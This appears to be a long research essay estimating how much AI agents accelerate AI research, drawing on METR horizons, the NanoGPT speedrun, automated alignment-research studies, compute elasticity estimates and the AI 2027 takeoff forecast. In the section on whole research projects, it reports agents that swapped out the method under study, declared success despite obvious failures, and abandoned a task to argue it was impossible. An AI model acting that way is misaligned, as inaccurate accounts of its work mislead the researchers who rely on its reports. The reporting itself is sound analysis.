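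The fivefold discount gives success rates close to OpenAI's own estimates. A horizon of 2.4 hours implies 47% success on three-hour tasks and 37% on six-hour tasks. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight. But the implied rates are for a model from February. If OpenAI's October models had longer horizons on METR's suite, as seems likely, the right discount for them is more than fivefold.

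In this example, doubling the horizon from 2.4 to 4.8 hours raises the time saved from 4.1 to 6.4 hours a week, and the progress multiplier from 1.04 to 1.06. An AI that never failed would save 19.5 hours a week, which would give a multiplier of 1.24. Exponential growth in horizons therefore doesn't produce exponential growth in the multiplier, as long as people still check the work and do the other ten hours themselves.

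### Tests passed and work accepted

METR's suite scores tasks automatically, mostly by running tests on the code. A maintainer deciding whether to accept a change also cares about things tests may not cover, such as documentation and readability. In follow-up work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

Even a moderate drop greatly reduces the time saved. Suppose maintainers accept three quarters of the work that passes tests, and the researcher redoes the rest. With the 2.4-hour horizon, the saving falls from 4.1 hours a week to 1.6, because briefing and checking take as long as before. The fivefold discount may already include some of this loss. Repairing a rejected change may also take much less time than redoing it.

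Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so artificial that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He cites differences from real work that METR itself listed: the agents don't have to deal with other agents, rarely have to use a limited resource sparingly, and seldom face a task where one mistake has serious consequences. AI researchers face all three conditions, since teams compete for chips and a bad run can waste days.

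These differences are good reasons to distrust the level of the horizon, but they don't necessarily distort its growth. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. This is only partly reassuring, because the messiest tasks in the suite may still be much tidier than real research.

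Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend is misleading too. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could do with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Results at lower success rates suggest growth about as fast as the trend or faster. OpenAI's estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. If β is between 0.6 and 1, the horizon became three to six times as long, compared with about three times for a doubling time of 131 days. As with OpenAI's earlier figures, both findings can be true if the agents improved on longer tasks without becoming dependable on short ones.

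### Can managers split long projects?

Lee raises a more basic objection to converting horizons into shares of work. Real tasks are often connected to other tasks and people, and goals can change along the way, so a month of research is not a chain of short tasks that AI could take over one at a time. METR's definition of a task reflects this by counting a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

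METR's results also show that AI agents complete long tasks more often than they would if each were a series of independent short tasks. Opus 4.6 has an 82% success rate on one-hour tasks, so it would complete eight independent ones in a row only 20% of the time. The fitted curve gives it a 56% success rate on eight-hour tasks. The difference may arise because agents correct their early mistakes, or because some long tasks are easy for AI throughout.

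The reply to the objection is that managers already divide work to suit whoever is doing it. A new employee who can't yet run a two-day project gets a series of smaller jobs, and someone checks each result. In the example with a 2.4-hour horizon, handing over a 16-hour task whole saves an average of half an hour. Splitting it into eight two-hour pieces, each with its own briefing and check, saves 3.9 hours. Splitting is worthwhile if planning the pieces and joining the results takes less than about 3.4 extra hours.

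Splitting a long project into pieces is realistic for much engineering work, where a lead can specify the parts in advance. In research, the result of one step often determines the next, so the researcher has to brief the agent one piece at a time, stay available in between, and remember what earlier pieces revealed. Splitting can therefore bring long research projects within reach of today's agents, but only if a researcher stays closely involved.

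## Experiments in which AI agents do research

Several experiments published in 2026 gave AI agents research problems to solve on their own, with little of the correction they would get from a researcher who splits a project into pieces. These experiments show which research steps agents can already manage alone, but they don't measure what people gain by working with AI.

### A contest to train a small model faster

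The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors all aim for the same accuracy on the same eight chips, but can change almost everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records, which cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. Experts have already found most of the obvious improvements, so the contest is a harder test than most benchmarks. It is also somewhat relevant to larger models, whose developers have adopted Muon, a training algorithm invented for the contest.

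METR (2026) used the contest to try out a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and people would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The agent's budget covers the model and the chips for its experiments.

To estimate how much human labour progress takes, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records. Together, these had taken about 142 hours and improved training speed by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record, then scaled up its estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost may well be higher, since the estimate excludes the published research that contributors built on and the time they spent discussing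 ideas.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and five days to improve on a record from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5% and an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and $2,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their programs again. At METR's price, $10,000 of human work would have bought a 4% speedup.

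The horizon depends heavily on that price:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading training data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring how long each training step took. The agents' work was "mostly fiddling with knobs", and some changes, such as freezing part of the model once it had almost reached the target, were too closely fitted to the contest.

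These results imply a small multiplier for the contest. Since January 2025, contributors have cut the training time by 57%, or about 5.5% a month, so a 1.5% gain equals about eight days of progress at that pace. If a new model came out every four months and each one produced another 1.5% gain, progress would be about 7% faster, a multiplier of 1.07. Counting only the changes that the maintainer would accept lowers the multiplier to 1.04.

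Both figures exclude any help that AI gives the human contributors, which METR didn't measure. Newer models might also do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

### Low apples and high apples

Ten runs of an agent that beats people on a budget of $1,000 probably don't give ten times the gain of one run, though the agent would be extremely valuable if they did. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains the shortfall by comparing the agent to a robot that picks low apples faster than a person but can't reach the high ones. Once the low apples are gone, running the robot for longer doesn't help.

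In the model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

q × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − q) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here q is the share of improvements that agents can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find improvements. Spending on agents appears only in the first term because agents can't find the other improvements.

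Suppose the agent can reach 20% of the improvements and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. With r_H at 0.1 and r_A at 1 per $1,000, people and agents working separately would find these shares:

| Amount spent | Found by people | Found by agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 9.5% | 12.6% |
| $1,840 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| $3,680 | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| $10,000 | 63.2% | 20.0% |

The expenditure horizon is about $1,840. Spending another $1,840 on people adds 14 percentage points, while spending it on the agent adds less than 3.

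A company saves the most by stopping the agent well before it reaches the horizon. After the company has spent about $810 on the agent, the next dollar buys as much progress from people as from the agent. By then the agent has found 11% of the improvements, which would have cost about $1,180 with people, so the company has saved about $370.

Most forecasting models assume that better AI permanently raises the pace of research. In the apple-picking model, a new agent gives a one-time gain, after which progress returns to the human pace. The multiplier stays above 1 only if stronger agents keep arriving. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to look like smooth progress in practice, partly because companies release new models often.

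The size of each gain depends on how much work others have already done on the code. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to his own training code over two days. It kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%. The gain may have been larger than in METR's study because fewer people had worked on the code. The speedrun record that METR started from also included some AI-made improvements, which left fewer easy ones to find.

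*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) gives some broader support to the idea that agents stop making progress beyond a certain point. It finds that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. METR's results fit this only partly. The two oldest AI models stalled early, but the newer ones kept gaining roughly the same amount with each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. The theoretical model also leaves out the possibility that a human discovery creates new easy improvements for agents to find.

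### A 52-fold speedup on one task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

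The 52-fold figure is how much faster a program ran, and it depends heavily on how inefficient the program was at the start. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. On the speedrun, where people had already removed most of the inefficiency, the best agent improved the result by 1.5%.

Even the task speedup is unknown, because Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude took to reach a 52-fold gain or how long a person would need. If every fourfold gain took a person as long as the first, a 52-fold gain would take 11 to 23 hours. It would take longer if later gains were harder to find.

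Suppose a researcher has one such job in a 160-hour month and can hand it over without spending any time on it. Saving 11 to 23 hours would give a labour multiplier of 1.08 to 1.17. Under the compute assumptions used in earlier sections, the progress multiplier would be 1.02 to 1.05. Because every model starts from the same code, the test is better evidence of Claude's large improvement at this kind of work than of the size of either multiplier.

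### Whole research projects

An agent speeding up a program has a clear score to improve. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, instead had agents try to write whole papers, from idea to final text, with little human help. Three of the four attempts failed. The agents ran on models from 2025, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

In one failed attempt, the agent hit time limits after 1% of the training steps. It then replaced the method under study with a simpler, more familiar one, so the experiment could no longer answer the original question. The agents also forgot earlier decisions and declared success despite obvious failures.

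The fourth attempt produced a paper on why a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) can fail. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. People still helped choose the idea and toned down the paper's claims.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave newer agents more time and money. They took a central research question from each of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the agents' answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has processed before. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments.

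The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. But the agents did all the engineering themselves. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents dropped the more ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its AI reviewers kept recommending rejection, and it responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unused.

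Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and found many of the same problems. This time the agent spent the $3,000 too fast, running out in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Still, the graders' main complaints were about badly chosen data and conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and such complaints are hard to explain as a matter of taste.

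It is less clear how much these failures matter for the multiplier. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up much of the work at a frontier company even if they can't write a good paper.

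### Agents against safety researchers

Agents do much better when a research problem comes with a score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

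In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested agents on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not seen.

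For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods per fault, while people supplied about four. If human and agent ideas were equally good on average, with scores that followed a bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about 1.0. The agents could therefore win just by trying more methods.

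Trying more often gives the agents an advantage when a trial needs one chip for half an hour. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. The advantage would be much smaller for ideas that the company can only test in a large training run.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In both, people had chosen the faults and the tests, and the agents had read a survey of earlier research, most of it presumably by people.

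In a more realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. This experiment is closer to AI improving its own successor, though Sonnet 5 worked only on faults that people had already defined.

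### Choosing the next step

Research taste is harder to test, but Anthropic looked for evidence of it in its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. The sessions involved open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

Anthropic picked 129 moments where a researcher took a detour. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

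Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. The result therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

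A model's overall win rate depends on how common detours are. If detours make up 10% of decisions, and the model wins on 64% of them and 20% of other decisions, it would win 24% of the time overall. Detours would have to make up 68% of decisions for it to win half the time. The 20% figure covers several models, so Mythos Preview's own rate may be higher.

The judge may also introduce bias, since it is a Claude model and may favour suggestions that resemble what it would have written. Nobody carried out the suggestions, so some that the judge rated highly might have failed. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. With only 129 moments, though, chance could explain part of the rise.

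A model with worse judgement than the researcher can still improve research if the researcher can tell which of its suggestions are good. Always following the model would avoid many detours but replace a larger number of strong decisions with weaker ones. If researchers could recognise the better option each time, they would gain even from a model that is right only once in five attempts. Anthropic's test doesn't show how well researchers can recognise the better option.

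### Which steps agents can do alone

| Step in the research cycle | Most relevant evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the question | Trehan and Chopra | Agents proposed ideas, and people helped to select them |
| Designing experiments | Kirgis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues | Poor on open questions, good with a quick and reliable score |
| Writing code, running and debugging | Kirgis and colleagues, METR, Anthropic's training-code task | Agents needed almost no help |
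| Analysing results and choosing what to do next | Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic's next-step comparison | Agents gave up on ideas too early, but their suggestions are improving |

Writing code, running experiments and debugging take up 22 hours of the hypothetical 40-hour week in the section on interviews. If agents made all of that work four times faster, the labour multiplier would be 1.70 and the progress multiplier 1.19. These estimates are probably too high, because a project can need little help with its engineering and still contain bugs that nobody has noticed.

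The multiplier could be higher in areas where a quick test can replace a researcher's judgement, because agents could also take over much of the design and analysis there, as they did in Chen and colleagues' study. A company could estimate how much of its research falls in such areas by recording how often a quick test correctly predicts the result of a full-scale training run.

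## Evidence on computing power as a limit to faster research

A company has to use experiment compute to answer research questions that a quick test can't settle, and better AI agents don't give it more chips. How much those agents speed up research therefore depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which the elasticity of substitution in the production function measures.

The table shows the progress multiplier for four values of this elasticity, with the usual labour weight of 0.4 and λ of 0.8.

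| Elasticity | Where the value comes from | Multiplier with 4 times the labour | Multiplier with 100 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | AI companies' spending, counting near-frontier experiments | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | Labour and capital in US manufacturing | 1.45 | 2.2 |
| 1 | The common Cobb-Douglas assumption | 1.56 | 4.4 |
| 2.58 | AI companies' spending, counting raw compute | 1.75 | 13 |

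According to Forethought, Epoch AI used the manufacturing figure to argue that AI-driven software progress would soon stall without more chips. The top and bottom rows come from one study of the same four companies.

### What AI companies chose to buy

Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. If chips can easily replace researchers, a company that wants to keep its costs down will move its spending towards chips. If it needs both in fixed proportion, compute per employee will hardly change. The estimating equation is

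ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The estimated σ is 2.58, so compute per employee rose about sixfold when wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best one, and those models grow every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. They took this number to be proportional to research compute divided by training compute, T, which adds a term:

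ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is within one standard error of zero. Raw compute became cheaper, but the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if more labor couldn't replace the experiments.

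| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test. However, the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, so with those prices labour and compute are weak complements even in the raw-compute version.

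A larger problem is that they had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that the reported figures were $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and that it isn't entirely clear what these mean.

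If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates of σ would stay the same, because only the constant in the equation would change. If the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, especially the near-frontier one. With a fixed ratio, every company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in that input. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong.

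The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and similar sources. Companies may also have bought chips, regardless of wages, because they expected larger models to work. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, and both later co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues that calls the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which models automated research, leaves the limits on experiment compute to future work.

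### How companies divide their research budgets

Compute's share of research spending gives a rough value for its weight in the production function, though it can't give the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is between 59% and 75%. With an elasticity of 1, quadrupling labour would then give a progress multiplier of 1.32 to 1.58.

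Ho and Whitfill also apply the share to the returns to research effort, λ/β. If compute has a weight of about two thirds and stays fixed while AI multiplies labour, only about a third of the returns remain. All of their central estimates then fall below 1, so software progress would not keep accelerating without more compute.

Most of the compute budget goes to work other than training the released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI with spending figures that two Chinese companies disclosed when they went public.

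| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* explains that the OpenAI estimate relies on media reports. For the other two, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final training runs from the computation each model needed, the likely price of chips and how efficiently each company used them. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. The remaining spending covers experiments of all sizes, but also synthetic training data and models the companies never released.

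Companies wouldn't use this much compute on experiments if they could easily do without them. But because experiments use so much, saving compute on them would be very valuable. If experiments take 90% of R&D compute, halving the compute each one needs would free 45% of the total, more than four times what the final training runs use.

Compute is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

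When labour and compute are complements, more chips make extra labour more useful. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, quadrupling labour multiplies research effort by 1.43 with today's chips, but by 2 with three times as many chips. The extra chips help only if the company can use them to run more experiments, which it can't do if each useful experiment also needs three times as much compute.

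### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

Near-frontier experiments matter more if new algorithms help only in large training runs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found little sign of this. They estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and their statistical fits suggested that changes in how performance scales with model size and data contributed very little.

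In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main algorithmic improvements. They compared modern Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9x gain, far less than 21.7x, the product of their separate gains. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to about 76x.

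They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers. At a low standard of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a higher standard it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the largest training runs of 2023 gives the following gains:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
| --- | --- |
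| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7x |
| Everything else | 2.6x |
| Total | About 3,360x |

The two changes whose gains depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. The 352x figure relies on a very long extrapolation, so a small error in the LSTM's measured trend would change it considerably. The study also stops at 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning, so it may not describe current research well.

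If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of measured software progress requires no new ideas. They calculate that a developer who trained the same kind of Transformer with ever more compute would appear to improve its algorithms by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against standard Transformers. AI can't speed up that part because it comes from buying chips. If it makes up half of measured progress and AI doubles the pace of the rest, the measured multiplier is 1.5. A company could avoid this problem by comparing new algorithms with its current ones at the same scale.

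Gundlach and colleagues also argue that limited compute makes good algorithms harder to find, but their results support this less well. The Transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in small runs, so researchers could have noticed its advantage with a small experiment. The change in the rule for balancing model size and data fits the argument better, because the old and new rules gave similar results in small runs and diverged only in larger ones. But that change contributed only about 16% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms that fail in small tests but would work in large ones may never have been tested at large scale, so the historical record can't show how many exist.

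Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that some past progress came from algorithms that work only at newly available scales, and that returns would be lower if hardware were fixed. He points out that OpenAI's estimate for image recognition, which holds capability fixed, had efficiency doubling every 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch AI's estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms for large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. With a fixed supply of chips, they argue, researchers would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. This is plausible, but measured progress has been slower at small scale. The 76-fold gain at small scale over 11 years is about 1.5x a year, compared with 2.1x a year for the 3,360-fold gain at large scale. Academics with few chips have long had reason to look for algorithms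 that improve small runs, though they never had the staff of a frontier company.

### Ways to learn more from the same chips

At an elasticity of 1, a company that halves the compute it needs per experiment gets a multiplier of 1.39. It would have to make its researchers 2.8 times as productive to gain as much from labour alone. Forethought and others propose several ways AI could reduce the compute that experiments need.

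Researchers could test ideas on smaller models and extrapolate, and Forethought argues that they have already had to. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken it, because larger runs may have produced some of that progress. In their tests, the improvements made after 2017 gave about the same gain at every size. Small experiments therefore seem reliable for incremental changes, but less so for changes in how to scale a model up.

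If bugs waste a fifth of all experiment compute, preventing every bug would give the company 25% more useful experiments and a multiplier of 1.11. The budget figures don't show how much compute bugs waste, though Denain and Wu mention failed jobs and debugging among the reasons experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs. AI could also increase the waste by writing experiment code with errors that nobody notices.

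**Better choice of experiments.** In the earlier example, picking the best of every three ideas raised the value of each experiment by 50% without using more chips. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Choosing better experiments could save more compute than preventing bugs, but the evidence that AI can do it is weak. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, the judge rarely preferred a model's suggestion when the researcher's own choice was strong.

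**More efficient use of chips.** Denain and Wu assume that the Chinese companies used 15–35% of their chips' peak speed in the first phase of training, and less in reinforcement learning. Raising that share from 25% to 50% would double the number of experiments the same chips could run. AI agents are well suited to this work because they can measure the result immediately. But the gains at a frontier company may be small, because its engineers have already done much of this work. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut language-model training time by 1% in 2025.

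Forethought adds that if algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same computing power. This could help progress accelerate later, but it doesn't raise today's multiplier, which compares two companies that start with the same software. It also doesn't help if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

Forethought has good reasons to distrust elasticities estimated in other industries. The estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, not a thousandfold, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods are also higher, perhaps because firms find new ways to use plentiful labour.

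The paper guesses that the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply an implausible maximum speed. That judgement is based on reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. Within this range, four times the labour gives a multiplier of 1.50 to 1.56, and a hundred times the labour gives 3.0 to 4.4. If this guess is right, the range is narrow enough for estimating today's multiplier.

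### Experiments that could measure the elasticity

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each discovers. They also want researchers to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, and to measure how much software progress comes from better data. They admit that a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

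Gundlach and colleagues have done part of the scaling work, but only with small models and without varying the training data. No one seems to have run the randomised trial. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed data from randomising the amounts of labour and experiment compute among the data they would like companies to produce. METR's speedrun study varied how much agents could spend, but its budgets combined the cost of running the agents with the cost of chips for experiments, so it can't separate their effects.

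A simple version of the trial would have four groups of teams: one with ordinary resources, one with four times the labour, one with four times the compute, and one with four times both. With a labour weight of 0.4, research effort would rise by these factors compared with the ordinary teams:

| Elasticity | 4 times the labour | 4 times the compute | 4 times both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
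| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.82 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 2.30 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 4 |

At an elasticity of 1, the separate gains from labour and compute multiply to give the combined gain (1.74 × 2.30 = 4). Labour and compute are complements if this product is smaller than the combined gain, and substitutes if it is larger.

Giving some teams four times as many human researchers would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead. But copies of one model may duplicate each other's work, and the small gain from adding them could then be mistaken for the effect of a compute shortage. A short trial could also underestimate the elasticity, because teams would have little time to find new ways of working.

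The cheapest option they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, like those in the productivity surveys. A company could check some of them by recording managers' predictions before a team receives more chips or staff, then comparing them with what the team achieves.

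## Forecasting models: the multipliers given to future AI systems

Without such experiments, forecasters have to estimate the multiplier of future AI from small polls and personal judgement. The best-known attempt is the takeoff forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025.

### AI 2027's four milestones

The forecast has four milestones, each with its own progress multiplier. The table also gives the median time people would take to reach the next milestone, without AI and with its help. Both columns assume that the company gets no additional chips.

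| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to next milestone, people only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A superhuman coder does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. A superhuman AI researcher can be run at the same speed and in the same number of copies, but it does the whole job of the best human researcher. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median one. Artificial superintelligence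 has a similar lead over people in every cognitive task.

The simulation takes the time humans would need to do the research without AI and divides it by a multiplier that rises as the work progresses. The geometric midpoint between 5 and 25 is about 11. At 11 times the human pace, four years of human research would take about four months, which is close to the simulated 0.3 years.

The people-only times are at least as uncertain as the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland get the 19 years by assuming that an AI as good as the median researcher takes ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and that matching the best researcher takes five more. Total research then grows 1.5-fold, from 10 years' worth to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so the total must grow 2.25-fold (1.5²), from 15 to about 34, which takes about 19 more years. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead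 of five, the same formula would give 60 years. For the last step, their 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

### Where the 5 comes from

For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume coding becomes about 100 times faster and ask how a company could use the speedup with the same chips. They guess a range for each effect.

| Effect | Guessed speedup |
| --- | --- |
| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
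| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Learning more from each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that copies of one model share | 0.8 to 1 |

As an example of the first effect, suppose a company's best team has 20% of the compute today. Giving it all of the compute might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one ended, and might go five times as fast.

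Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the five ranges gives 5.8, which is also the median of the authors' simulation (90% interval 3.4 to 10). They rounded it to 5 and called it "just a guess". The five ranges don't cover help with choosing experiments, and including it would raise the figure.

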